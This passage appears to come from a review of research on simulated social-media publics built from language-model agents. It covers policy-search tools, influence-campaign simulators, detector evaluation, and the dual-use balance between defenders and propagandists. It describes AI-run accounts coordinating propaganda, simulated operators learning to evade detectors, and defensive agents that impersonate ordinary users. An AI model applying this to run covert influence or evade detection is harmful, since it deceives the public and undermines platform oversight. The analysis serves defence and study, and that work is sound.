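Mi and colleagues devised the interventions in MF-LLM themselves, whereas Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PolicySim*, use a program to devise them. They want platforms to test their policies on simulated users first, because a trial on real users reveals a harmful policy only after it has done some harm.

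PolicySim adjusts either the recommender, which decides who sees which post, or exposure control, which sets the chance that a user's posts get past the platform's filter. It adjusts the recommender to bring people with opposing views into contact without making them abusive, and exposure control to limit misinformation.

The search method is a *contextual bandit*. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of slot machines must divide the money between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also knows something about each machine before choosing. When PolicySim tunes the recommender, each "machine" is a pairing of one user with one post, and the context includes the user's profile, recent memories and social connections. Each round has four steps:

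1. A small neural network predicts the reward from each pairing.
2. Another network estimates how far that prediction might be too low. This gives pairings that the program knows little about a chance to prove themselves.
3. The program adds the two numbers and recommends the posts with the highest totals.
4. The simulated users react, and the program uses the rewards to improve both networks.

For contact between opposing views, the reward is

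reward = (difference in stance ÷ 2) × engagement × (1 − 4 × toxicity), or zero if the last term is negative

Stance runs from −1 to 1, and toxicity, a measure of abusiveness, runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a firm supporter (1) replies to a post by a firm opponent (−1), and this kind of reaction has an engagement weight of 1. A reply with a toxicity of 0.1 earns a reward of 1 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, and a reply with a toxicity of 0.25 or more earns nothing. In the misinformation reward, the program gains a point when a user stops being misinformed and loses one when a user becomes misinformed. Swapping the gain and the loss would train the same program to spread the falsehood.

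Huang and colleagues built their simulated users from the profiles and posts of 924 Twitter accounts interested in politics, and trained a language model to react as the real users had. After training, the model chose the same kind of action as the real user 65.6% of the time, up from 60.6%. The sample contains only 302 follow links, so it is a poor test of how posts spread between followers.

The recommender test used news about anti-abortion legislation from June 2022, after the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. In the misinformation test, a fifth of the users began by posting a misleading claim about gun registration. Huang and colleagues compared PolicySim with two standard bandit methods. Epsilon-greedy usually chooses the option that has performed best so far and occasionally tries a random one, while UCB (upper confidence bound) gives a bonus to options whose value is uncertain.

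| Method | Interactions across viewpoints | Toxicity | Average stance | Spread of stance | Misinformed users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 4% | 0.056 | 0.014 | 0.47 | 40% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 14% | 0.043 | 0.184 | 0.42 | 26% |
| UCB | 50% | 0.063 | 0.026 | 0.34 | 30% |
| PolicySim | 56% | 0.039 | 0.376 | 0.48 | 24% |

PolicySim came first on both goals. On misinformation it beat epsilon-greedy by only two percentage points, and the paper does not report how much these results vary between runs. The program was also trained and tested in the same simulated world, so it may have learned what works on these agents rather than on people.

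The paper gives too little attention to the average stance, which rose from almost neutral to 0.376 under PolicySim. A positive stance means support for anti-abortion legislation. Nobody had asked for this shift, but the reward counts contact between opponents and ignores which side gains, so the program had no reason to avoid it. In a further experiment with five repeats, the average ended at the equivalent of 0.013, so the shift may have been due to chance. Either way, a platform that monitored only its chosen goals would not have noticed it. Huang and colleagues also write that the spread of stances fell, which they take as a sign of greater diversity. In their table it rose slightly, from 0.47 to 0.48, and a fall would have meant that opinions had become more alike.

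### Searching by hand

A person can also search for interventions. *POSIM* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator with one module to insert interventions, another to run the simulation and a third to measure the results, which help the user design the next attempt. An intervention can be an official statement to everybody, an instruction to one opinion leader or a change to the platform's recommendations. The simulator regularly saves its state, so the user can try different interventions from the same starting point. The runs therefore match until the intervention, whereas it was unclear whether they did in IntervenSim's retirement experiment.

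In POSIM's best-known result, empathetic messages meant to calm people worsened the simulated public's mood under certain conditions. Officials might want such a tool because, relying on intuition, they might never have tested that possibility. But POSIM's simulated users start with preset attitudes. Those designed to be curious, for example, believe that "the more information is suppressed, the more it deserves investigation". If a search for strategies in POSIM found that restriction works poorly, the result might only reflect that preset belief.

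### What a full search would cost

IntervenSim takes 482 seconds to simulate one week and has five types of intervention. There are 35 ways to choose one intervention and its day (5 types × 7 days), and 525 ways to choose two interventions on different days (21 pairs of days × 25 combinations of types).

| Interventions in the week | Possible plans | Time to simulate each plan once |
|---|---|---|
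| One | 35 | 4.7 hours |
| Two, on different days | 525 | 70 hours |
| Three, on different days | 4,375 | 24 days |

This calculation is only an illustration. Zhang and colleagues did not run such a search, and they say they do not advocate using IntervenSim's output to prescribe how institutions should intervene. The source agents choose interventions guided by a policy priority, but they don't first simulate the consequences of each option, as a search would.

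These times assume that the simulations run one after another. Because the runs are independent, ten copies of the system could cover all 525 two-step plans in about seven hours. Testing each of the 35 single interventions 30 times, to separate real differences from random variation, would take 141 hours on one copy and 14 hours on ten. A bandit algorithm could shorten this by stopping tests early for options that do badly. Comparing different drafts of an announcement would add time, because each draft is another option to test.

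A search doesn't need a large language model either. Before fine-tuning, MF-LLM was more accurate with a 1.5-billion-parameter model (KL divergence 0.645) than with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini (1.647), whose simulated users kept repeating phrases such as "really heartbreaking". Getting good data on the public in question is likely to be a greater obstacle than the cost of computing.

### Why the chosen plan tends to disappoint

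Suppose that all 35 single interventions would work equally well. The simulator's forecasts would still differ, because each contains some error. The search picks the option with the highest forecast, which in this case is the one with the most favorable error, so the actual result will usually be worse than the forecast. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and showed that the shortfall can be substantial.

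The reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are equally good and each forecast has an independent, normally distributed error. The highest forecast is, on average, 0.85 standard deviations too high. The same calculation gives about 2.1 standard deviations for 35 options and about 3 for 525. If the standard deviation is 2 million views, the highest of 35 forecasts will be too high by about 4.2 million views on average. Searching more options therefore tends to produce a higher top forecast even when no option is better than the others.

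The overstatement is smaller when some options really are better than others. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to* the paper (2007) fixed a mistake in some of its figures but kept this finding. They recommend adjusting each forecast with Bayesian methods, which combine it with what the planner knew beforehand. In a simple version, the planner moves each forecast towards the average of all the options:

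adjusted forecast = average + *w* × (forecast − average)

*w* = variance of the true effects ÷ (variance of the true effects + variance of the errors)

If the standard deviation is 1 million views for the true effects and 2 million for the errors, *w* is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. A plan that seems to be 5 million views better than average is then probably only 1 million better. In the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician recalls publishing an article a year after Smith and Winkler that also used this kind of analysis.

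When every forecast is equally uncertain, the adjustment does not change the ranking. It then matters only to users who need to know the size of an effect, such as the health agency.

Unequal uncertainty is worse because it also affects which option ranks first. Suppose IntervenSim's errors are three times as large for prohibitions as for other interventions, which is plausible because it has no feed from which to remove posts. If all 35 options were equally good, one of the seven prohibitions would rank first about 85% of the time. The search would therefore tend to recommend the type of intervention that the simulator predicts least accurately.

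Repeating the runs reduces random variation but doesn't correct mistakes built into the model. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models against national surveys, controlled experiments and a real deliberative poll, in which ordinary citizens discuss an issue and report their views before and after. The simulated citizens exchanged arguments and often changed their positions. But even when given the profiles of real participants, they failed to reproduce the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed. A search for the most persuasive argument would therefore find the one that best persuades the simulated citizens, not necessarily real people. If the winning intervention loses its advantage in a different simulator, it probably won because of a quirk in the first one.

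Opponents react too. Suppose an announcement on day two scores 8 if the authority's critics stay quiet and 3 if they respond with a new accusation, while an announcement on day five scores 6 if they stay quiet and 5 if they respond. A search that ignores the critics' reaction picks day two, but a cautious planner would pick day five because its worst score is higher. Critics with access to the same simulator could also work out which day the authority is likely to choose and publish their accusation just before it.

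Finally, people can change how they respond once they learn that officials use simulators. A simulator built on past events is based on responses to officials who mostly didn't use one. If parents discover that the school authority picks the day and type of its statements by computer to get the most favourable reaction, they may trust the next statement less. IntervenSim simulates each event separately, so a search for the best intervention would include the benefit of a well-timed statement this week but not the loss of trust next month.

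### Signs that a tool has become a planner

The stated purpose of a system is a poor guide to whether it forecasts or plans, since "governance" and "decision support" can mean either. Its design is more informative. A reader can look for these features:

- **A score for outcomes.** A forecaster measures its error against real events. A planner also has a reward, utility or objective that says which events are desirable.
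- **Automatic choice of options.** The program generates or selects interventions itself.
- **Feedback from results to choices.** The outcome of one run changes which intervention the program tries next.
- **Advice as output.** The user receives a recommended action, date or target, or an alert that it is time to act.
- **Rival planners as baselines.** Epsilon-greedy and UCB are ways of choosing, so a paper that reports beating them is making a claim about planning.

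| System | What it scores | Who chooses the interventions | What happens to the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntervenSim | fit to real traffic | source agents or the researchers | the researchers compare a few altered histories |
| MF-LLM | fit to real posts | the researchers | a forecast rise prompts a warning, and the researchers compare two plans |
| POSIM | fit to real events, then measures such as sentiment | the user | the user designs the next intervention |
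| PolicySim | two rewards for desired outcomes | the program | the program updates its own policy |

By these signs, PolicySim is a planner and IntervenSim is still a forecaster. MF-LLM and POSIM support planning but leave the choice to a person. This classification describes the simulators as their developers built them, but a user can turn any simulator that accepts an intervention as input and returns a measurable result into a planner by writing a short program that tries the options and keeps the best.

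## Simulating influence campaigns in order to defend against them

A search program of that kind would be useful to someone running an influence operation. Some researchers conclude that defenders should simulate such operations first, and have built simulators with agents that represent both the propagandists and the public.

### The case for rehearsal

Defenders usually recognise a campaign late. Suppose accounts posing as parents complain about school meals for a month and then accuse the authority of hiding spoiled pork. Each post looks ordinary, and an investigator can see the pattern only by comparing the accounts over several weeks. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) add in *IO Factory* that outside researchers often can't make this comparison, because platforms restrict access to their data and a campaign may run across several platforms.

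Researchers who do get the data rarely know which accounts belonged to a campaign. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) points out that a platform's lists of removed accounts include only those its existing methods caught. The messaging platform Telegram publishes no such lists. In a simulation, researchers decide which accounts belong to the campaign, so they can count how many a detector finds.

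Detectors trained on old campaigns also perform poorly on new ones. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses guilty accounts or flags innocent ones. Detectors scored 0.84 to 0.92 on the state actor they were trained on and 0.52 to 0.55 on a different one.

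Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) make the best-known call for simulation in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They define a swarm as a set of AI-run accounts that keep stable identities, work towards a shared goal and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. To test a platform's defences, they propose releasing such agents into an artificial network that copies the platform's connections, posting rhythm and recommendations, then using the resulting records to recalibrate detectors. They think simulation may be the only reliable way to see how a swarm behaves, because defenders can't inspect how a real one makes decisions. They separately propose that AI companies submit their models to standardised "stress-tests" of persuasiveness in time for major political events.

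Simulated swarms behave the way their designers expect swarms to behave, so a detector tuned on them might have missed Storm-1516, which relied mainly on paid influencers. Schroeder and colleagues are also partly making a prediction. They note that 1% of users saw 70% of the content in Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, but they expect AI to remove some of the limits that held back human operators.

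### How IO Factory represents a campaign

IO Factory, which shares three authors with that article, is the most detailed published simulator of a whole campaign. It runs on OASIS and adds three kinds of agent. Civilians represent the public, and the simulator measures their beliefs. Operators run public accounts for the campaign. A manager, whom the civilians never see, reviews progress and sends the operators guidance. The campaign has ten phases, covering preparation, publication, spread and assessment.

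The platform and the campaign are separate models, so a researcher can change one and leave the other as it is. A defender could run the same campaign under two feed algorithms to see which exposes fewer people to it.

In IO Factory, a post can't change anyone's mind merely by existing. The feed or a search has to show it to a civilian, and if the encounter meets the study's criteria, the simulator creates an exposure record. A language model then acts as judge, rating the post's relevance, stance and persuasiveness, and its own confidence in the reading. Finally, a fixed formula updates the civilian's belief, which is a number from 0 to 10:

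change in belief = persuasiveness × trust in the source × personal weight × repetition weight × topic rate × direction × judge's confidence

Suppose the belief is that the school authority covered up the spoiled pork, and a parent sees the same accusation for the second time. The values here are invented.

| Factor | Where it comes from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | the judge | 0.6 |
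| Trust in the source | the parent's current state | 0.5 |
| Personal weight | the parent's settings | 1 |
| Repetition weight | how often the parent has seen the post | 0.5 |
| Topic rate | the researchers' settings | 0.2 |
| Direction | whether the post supports or opposes the belief | +1 |
| Confidence | the judge | 0.8 |

The change is 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.024, so a parent at 5 moves to 5.024. The first sighting, with a repetition weight of 1, would have added 0.048. If the weight kept halving, the total change from this post would never exceed 0.096, however often it was repeated. IO Factory lets researchers set a minimum weight so that every further repeat still adds a little more.

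Anyone can inspect and change the assumptions in this formula, as in the older rule-based models. For example, it assumes that clumsy propaganda cannot push a reader in the opposite direction.

### What the campaigns achieved in the simulator

Olejnik and colleagues ran each campaign alongside a matched baseline with the same civilians and platform but no operators or manager. Their main result is the *directional lift*, the extra movement towards the campaign's goal:

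lift = *q* × [(final − initial average with the campaign) − (final − initial average without it)]

where *q* is 1 if the campaign wants to raise the belief and −1 if it wants to lower it. If trust in an institution fell from 6.0 to 5.5 with a hostile campaign and from 6.0 to 5.8 without one, the lift would be −1 × (−0.5 + 0.2) = 0.3.

Each of the two experiments had 13 matched pairs of runs, with 10,000 civilians in every run and 1,000 operators in the campaign runs. One experiment covered the first two goals in the table together, and the other covered only the third.

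| Campaign's goal | Lift (0–10 scale) | Exposures that changed the belief | Civilians' posts on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 | 29.3% | 1.0% |
| More trust in Russia | 0.130 | 33.5% | 2.9% |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 | 90.4% | 42.6% |

All three lifts are statistically distinguishable from zero, but they are small (1.3% to 3.4% of the scale) given that there was one operator for every ten civilians and about half of the civilians had some recorded interaction with an operator's account. Their small size is not reassuring, because it depends heavily on the topic rate, which the researchers set. Doubling that rate would double the effect of each exposure.

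The insect and Russia campaigns produced almost equal lifts, but civilians wrote about three times as many posts about Russia as about insects. IO Factory measures what people believe separately from what they talk about, and a defender who watched only the conversation would have missed most of the insect campaign. The larger lift for public institutions doesn't show that trust in them is easier to damage, because that experiment also differed in its content and number of goals.

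Olejnik and colleagues say that their figures do not estimate real-world persuasion. The civilians, the platform's rules and the belief scale are artificial. The judge is a language model, and nobody has checked its readings against human ones. A different model might write different propaganda or grade it differently. The significance tests show only that the program reliably produces a lift.

The baseline removes 1,000 active accounts, so the lift combines the effect of the propaganda with any effect of having more accounts on the platform. A third set of runs, in which the operators post about an unrelated topic such as gardening, would separate the two.

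A single larger run, with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, showed only that the software works at that size. Olejnik and colleagues have so far simulated the attack and left moderation, counter-campaigns and other defences to future work. For now, the benefit to defenders is the records the simulation produces.

### Coordination, correction and disruption

Smaller studies have looked at particular parts of a campaign. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) examined what coordinated AI accounts look like from the outside. The researchers placed 10 operators among 40 ordinary agents on a simulated version of X and told the operators to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. Some groups of operators knew only this goal, some also knew who their teammates were, and some held regular meetings to agree on a strategy. The researchers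 ran each arrangement three times.

| | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Overlap in what operators re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Overlap in what ordinary agents re-shared | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary agents' re-shares per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Ordinary agents' comments per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

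Orlando and colleagues emphasise that agents who knew their teammates coordinated almost as much as agents who met to plan, even without any guidelines on how to coordinate. But in their appendix, they describe the instructions for the "teammates known" groups as containing "explicit instructions for coordination". The rise from 82% to 96% may therefore show only that the agents did as they were told.

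The difference in overlap is more useful to a defender, and it withstands this objection because it was already there when operators knew only their goal. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that the researchers advise platforms to look less at single posts and more at how accounts behave together. The researchers also report consistent results from a later run with 500 agents. But operators made up a fifth of the accounts in the original experiment, which makes them far easier to detect than a few hundred accounts among millions.

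*Competing LLM Agents in a Non-Cooperative Game of Opinion Polarisation* (Qasmi, Naseem and Nasim, 2025) examines how a defender should spend a limited budget. One language model spread misinformation among 50 simulated people and another corrected it, taking turns. Stronger corrections used up more of the corrector's budget. A burst of strong corrections at the start raised the corrector's support to a peak of 52%, compared with 50% without the burst, but drained the budget and at first increased polarisation. The difference in support amounts to one simulated person. Two judge models also often disagreed about how strong a message was.

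The polarisation result may come from an error. The game uses a bounded-confidence rule, like IntervenSim, but the paper prints it as

new opinion = old opinion + μ × (old opinion − neighbour's opinion)

which moves people away from their neighbours. With μ at 0.9, a person at 0.4 who hears from a neighbour at 0.2 ends up at 0.58. The sign may be a misprint. If the program contains the same formula, though, people would tend to drift apart whatever the corrector did.

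An earlier study, *TrendSim* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2024), simulated malicious comments on ten trending topics, using profiles based on 1,000 real users. Attackers made up 0%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, users' average mood fell from 0.653 with no attackers to 0.614 with 10%, but only to 0.610 with 50%. If that held on a real platform, cutting the attackers from half of the participants to a tenth would do little to improve the mood. The effect differed greatly between topics, and on those that were gloomy to begin with, the mood did not change even when half of the participants were attackers. Automatic filtering of comments reduced the harm in most cases.

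*Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) compares several defences against the same kind of attack, which is closer to what a platform needs. Some defences assigned users to act as moderators, and others changed the platform for everyone, for example by adding neutral posts to people's feeds. Most of them reduced polarisation but generally did not return it to its pre-attack level. Moderators who argued against the prevailing view around them helped during an attack but could increase polarisation when there was no attack. A platform would therefore need a good way to detect attacks before it could safely use that defence.

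### Agents that calm people down

*EvoCorps* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and sends coordinated agents into the discussion on the defenders' side. One agent watches for polarisation, another plans a response, a third writes it with supporting evidence, and a group of "amplifiers" spreads it. The amplifiers adopt the identities of ordinary users, experts and community figures.

Lin and colleagues tested this on 50 simulated users over 30 steps. A language model graded how extreme the users' views were and how positive they sounded, each from 0 to 100.

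| Condition at the end of the run | Extremity | Positive tone |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no intervention | 44.7 | 33.4 |
| Attack, no defence | 45.1 | 25.1 |
| Attack, then fact-checking and removal of posts | 41.8 | 29.0 |
| Attack, EvoCorps | 31.1 | 39.2 |
| Attack, EvoCorps without amplifiers | 43.2 | 26.9 |

The attack raised extremity by only 0.4 points. EvoCorps then lowered it by 14, far below the level in a discussion without an attack. Most of this reduction was therefore a change in what ordinary users would otherwise have thought, made without their agreement, rather than a repair of damage done by attackers.

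The disguises make the problem worse, because they would make EvoCorps itself an influence operation on a real platform, whatever its purpose. Lin and colleagues recognise this, and their ethics statement says that any real agents must be labelled as AI and must not impersonate people. But they did not test labelled agents, and they acknowledge that people may resist a message because it comes from a machine. The last row of the table doesn't show how well labelled agents would work either, since it reports a test that removed the amplifiers altogether instead of removing their disguise.

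People can mute a labelled fact-checking bot or leave a platform that uses one, but they can't refuse an intervention they don't know about. Making people's responses less extreme also isn't always an improvement. Parents whose children ate spoiled pork have good reason to be furious, and EvoCorps would count it as a success if they calmed down, even if the authority had done nothing to earn it. Schroeder and colleagues call counter-messaging by AI agents perhaps the most perilous of their proposed defences, because a government could use it to suppress dissent. They would allow it only with clear labels, independent oversight and public criteria for what counts as manipulation.

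### Which results help defenders more

A result favours defenders when they can act on it more easily than an operator can. For example, platforms have logs of what each user saw and operators generally don't, so a finding about how a campaign reaches people through the feed is mostly useful to platforms.

Signs of coordination favour defenders less clearly, because operators can try to avoid any sign that a paper describes. But doing so may reduce their reach, since accounts that stop re-sharing one another also stop giving one another an audience. Tian and Rizoiu found that simulated operators who learned to seek engagement became easier to detect, though some kept an advantage in engagement after they had also learned to evade detection.

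| Result | Use to a defender | Use to an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure records | find the accounts and feeds that carried a campaign | limited without the platform's logs |
| Signs of coordination | look for them in real data | avoid them, at some cost in reach |
| Comparison of defences | choose the best one | learn which ones are weak |
| The most susceptible groups, or the most damaging positions in a network | protect them first | target them first |
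| Agents trained to evade detectors | train better detectors | copy their behaviour |

The fourth row is the most evenly balanced. TrendSim reports which kinds of user suffered most from hostile comments, and Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues report which choice of accounts lets a few manipulators do the most damage. Defenders and operators can both use such findings immediately, and operators don't need access to a platform's data to do so.

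Which part of the situation the researchers simulate also matters. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a "digital twin" of discussion on Telegram about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, using 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels. They set it up with data from March to May 2025 and tested it on the following three months, which included the June war between Israel and Iran. The twin followed the daily volume of messages about the conflict better than a statistical model did (a correlation of 0.86, against 0.64). But on the first day of the war, the simulated volume rose 2.2-fold, while the real volume rose 10.6-fold.

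They then inserted invented campaigns about fictional events into both the twin and the real messages. The best detector caught loud campaigns among the real messages but missed quiet ones. Every detector failed in the twin, where the simulated channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones, so the campaign's similar posts did not stand out. The same lack of variety weakens forecasts of public opinion. For testing detectors, it seems better to simulate only the campaign and hide it among real messages. This also reduces the danger of misuse, since researchers don't need to build or release a model of the public's responses.

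### What would show a net benefit

Tian and Rizoiu provide some of the most direct evidence that simulating influence campaigns can help detect real ones. Their detector, trained against simulated operators, scored 0.81 on real actors absent from its training data, while one trained only on past campaigns scored 0.62. However, the test used archived Twitter campaigns, whose operators were not responding to the detector.

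A platform would also need to know how many innocent accounts the detector flags. Suppose it catches 80% of an operation's accounts and wrongly flags 1% of all others. On a platform with a million accounts, 1,000 of them in the operation, it would flag 800 of the operation's accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so about 93% of the flagged accounts would be innocent. If a fifth of the accounts belonged to the operation, as in the experiment by Orlando and colleagues, that share would fall to about 5%. A detector can therefore look much better in a small simulation than it would on a real platform. Its errors may also be unfair, since in TeleTwin's tests on real data, false alarms fell more heavily on some political perspectives than on others.

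Finally, someone has to compare the gain to defenders with the gain to operators. One way would be to have two expert teams plan campaigns about fictional events in a closed test, only one of them with access to the simulator. The researchers would then try to detect both campaigns with an old detector and with one trained on simulations. Suppose they caught these invented shares of the accounts:

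| | Old detector | Detector trained on simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Team without the simulator | 60% | 80% |
| Team with the simulator | 35% | 65% |

If the simulator is public and platforms adopt the new detector, the detection rate rises from 60% to 65%, a small net benefit. If operators use the simulator and platforms keep the old detector, the rate falls to 35%. None of these studies compared such outcomes, and the second is realistic. Luca Luceri, a researcher on the USC study, told Ballon that platforms may hesitate to detect bots aggressively because that could reduce their active user counts.

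## Estimating who could misuse a simulator and what they would gain

The gain from misusing a simulator is the difference between the harm a user could do with it and the harm the same user could do with polls, live tests and experience. A platform can show two versions of a notice to real users and see the same day which one worked, so it has little need for simulated users. An operator abroad who has never spoken to a Chinese parent may have no better way to predict how Chinese parents would respond.

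### Powers, data and alternatives

A forecast is useful only if the user can carry out the intervention. This table covers IntervenSim's five types.

| User | Prohibition | Refutation | Publicity | Response | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government with power over platforms | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Platform | yes | yes, with labels and notes | yes, through recommendations | yes | about its own decisions |
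| News outlet | no, but it can ignore a story | yes | yes | yes, in editorials | about its own affairs |
| Political campaign | no | yes | yes, often paid | yes | on its own behalf |
| Covert foreign operator | generally no | in disguise | in disguise | in disguise | only by forgery |
| Small group | no | to few people | to few people | to few people | to few people |

These users differ most clearly in their power to prohibit content. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes how Chinese officials combine censorship with organised commenting at home but generally cannot censor abroad. A forecast of the best day to block a story would therefore help an authoritarian government much more against its own citizens than against a foreign public.

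The next table compares what the same users know. The gains in the last column are judgements based on the other two columns, as nobody has measured these gains.

| User | Data it holds | What it would do without a simulator | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government with power over platforms | platform records, surveys, officials' reports | buy monitoring services, rely on censors' experience | moderate |
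| Platform | what each user saw and did | test changes on real users | small, except for changes too risky to test |
| News outlet | its readers' clicks and subscriptions | test headlines, trust its editors | small |
| Political campaign | voter files, polls, donor records | run polls, focus groups and advert tests | small, mostly lower costs |
| Covert foreign operator | public posts, reactions to its own accounts | try messages from fake accounts, hire locals | moderate where it knows the audience poorly |
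| Small group | public posts | guess, or copy what worked for others | large in skill, small in effect |

If the government's censors delete angry posts about the spoiled pork and parents learn not to write them, a simulator built on the remaining posts will forecast a calmer public than the real one. But monitoring services rely on the same posts, so the simulator could still be a better guide than they are, even though both are poor.

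A covert operator can learn how real people react by posting from fake accounts, but it may lose the accounts each time, and it can't withdraw a false story that people have already seen. A simulator would let it test stories in private and discard the weak ones. A political campaign could save money by replacing some of its polling with simulated voters, but it can already survey real voters lawfully.

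### Skill and audience

A rough calculation shows how much the size of the audience matters. Suppose each user chooses the most promising of ten messages, and predicted and real effects again follow a joint normal distribution. Then, on average,

extra people persuaded = (*r* with the simulator − *r* without it) × 1.54 × σ × people reached

where *r* is the correlation between predicted and real effects, and σ is the standard deviation of the messages' real effects. The best of ten normally distributed values is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The figures below are invented and assume that σ is half a percentage point.

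| User | *r* without the simulator | *r* with it | People reached | Extra people persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 0.50 | 0.60 | 50 million | 38,500 |
| Platform | 0.90 | 0.90 | 50 million | 0 |
| News outlet | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1 million | 385 |
| Political campaign | 0.60 | 0.65 | 5 million | 1,925 |
| Covert foreign operator | 0.20 | 0.40 | 80,000 | 123 |
| Small group | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2,000 | 5 |

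The small group's judgement improves the most, but it persuades only five more people, while the government persuades 38,500 more with a third of the improvement. If the covert operator placed its story in an outlet that reached 2 million people, the same simulator would help it persuade about 3,080 extra people instead of 123. The danger of a release therefore depends on how many people a likely user can reach, as well as on how accurate the simulator is.

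The calculation counts every persuaded person equally, so it understates the danger from a group that wants to provoke a few people to violence. For now, simulators are of limited use to such a group because they have been poor at reproducing extreme views.

### Earlier attempts to simulate a public

Interest in using simulated people for politics is much older than language models. In 1959 the advertising man Edward Greenfield founded the Simulmatics Corporation, which employed academics to simulate the American electorate. Two of its researchers, Ithiel de Sola Pool and Robert Abelson, described the method in *The Simulmatics Project* (1961). They used more than 100,000 interviews from old opinion polls to divide voters into 480 types, such as poorer white Catholic women in eastern cities who supported the Democrats. They then estimated how a change in the campaign would alter each type's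 vote.

In August 1960 Simulmatics sent reports to John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign. In one of them, the company concluded that Kennedy had already lost most of the votes he would lose because of his Catholicism, and that arguing about it openly could win over Catholics and people who resented prejudice. In September Kennedy gave a well-known speech on the subject in Houston.

The advice is documented, but its influence on Kennedy is inferred. He also had his own pollster, and his press secretary, Pierre Salinger, later denied that the campaign had used the simulation. Pool and Abelson reported a correlation of 0.82 between simulated and actual results across northern states, even though none of their data was more recent than October 1958. The simulation forecast state results well, but that did not test its advice about religion.

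The US military has also wanted to simulate societies. In 1964 the Army planned Project Camelot, a study intended to produce a model for predicting and influencing social change in developing countries. It cancelled the project the next year, after an outcry in Chile. In the 2000s researchers at Purdue University worked with the military on the Sentient World Simulation, a proposed computer model of whole populations. Their concept paper listed testing psychological operations among the simulation's uses. In 2017 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a programme called SocialSim to simulate how information spreads online. These projects show an interest in forecasting and shaping populations, but not that anyone ever used a simulator to choose the message for a real operation.

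### GoLaxy and the market for managing opinion

Internal files from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences, give the clearest recent view of what a state might buy. In 2025 someone sent researchers at Vanderbilt University a link to 399 pages of these files, which Goldstein and Benson made public in *The GoLaxy Documents*. The source appears to have been a disgruntled employee, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Most of the dated files are from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

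In one briefing, GoLaxy describes its "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, which it says draws on 8 million sources. Its two examples of events it followed are Hong Kong's national security law and a planned visit to Taiwan by the American politician Mike Pompeo. The company picked out more than 3,000 main participants, over 100 opinion leaders and more than 20 news outlets from 9.66 million Twitter users and 180,000 users in Hong Kong. It then looked for flaws in critics' arguments and for divisions among the critics.

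This is monitoring and targeting, which relies on what people have already said. A simulator would forecast what they will say next, and no such tool appears in the news accounts of the files. But in December 2023, before an election in Taiwan, GoLaxy recommended messages that could exploit differences in public opinion there. A company that sells such advice would have an obvious use for a simulated Taiwanese public, though this is an inference.

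People who have studied the GoLaxy files disagree about how advanced the company is. In The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Benson says AI-generated propaganda is already here and stresses how well GoLaxy's fake identities adapt. Ohlberg thinks fully autonomous systems are still largely in testing, and cites researchers who found the company's fake accounts at an early stage of development. GoLaxy denies building a bot network. Ohlberg's reading seems safer, because a company briefing officials about its own product has reason to exaggerate. One campaign in the files used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise for China's pandemic policy, and The New York Times found little sign that it had an effect.

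Demand from ordinary Chinese officials is better documented than GoLaxy's abilities. In 2016 a central directive required government units at every level to respond promptly to public-opinion incidents. Ohlberg describes the market that followed, in which universities, courts, hospitals and tax offices buy software that is supposed to flag criticism before it spreads. GoLaxy was advertising such a system as early as 2009, citing the 2008 Sanlu milk powder scandal as its example. Authorities in minor cities now also want their suppliers to monitor Western platforms and control thousands of fake accounts.

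Buyers like these would probably see a simulator as an upgrade to a service they already pay for, and they have the power to act on its forecasts. A local government's use of a simulator to bury the pork story would not count as a covert foreign operation under most definitions, but it could do more damage than one.

Security agencies want predictions about individuals too. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) uses a newer leak of corporate files to describe software that profiles people and flags potential threats before dissent emerges. This software differs from a model of how parents would respond to an announcement because it is meant to identify likely dissenters.

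### Proposals and tools for rehearsal

Some American writers openly propose using AI to plan influence operations abroad. In *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Yayboke argues that the United States has paid too little attention to the audience and timing of its messages. He would have AI agents map a foreign country's online sources, track changes in what people discuss, and recommend when and where to release a message. He opposes using these tools at home and wants humans to control several points in the process.

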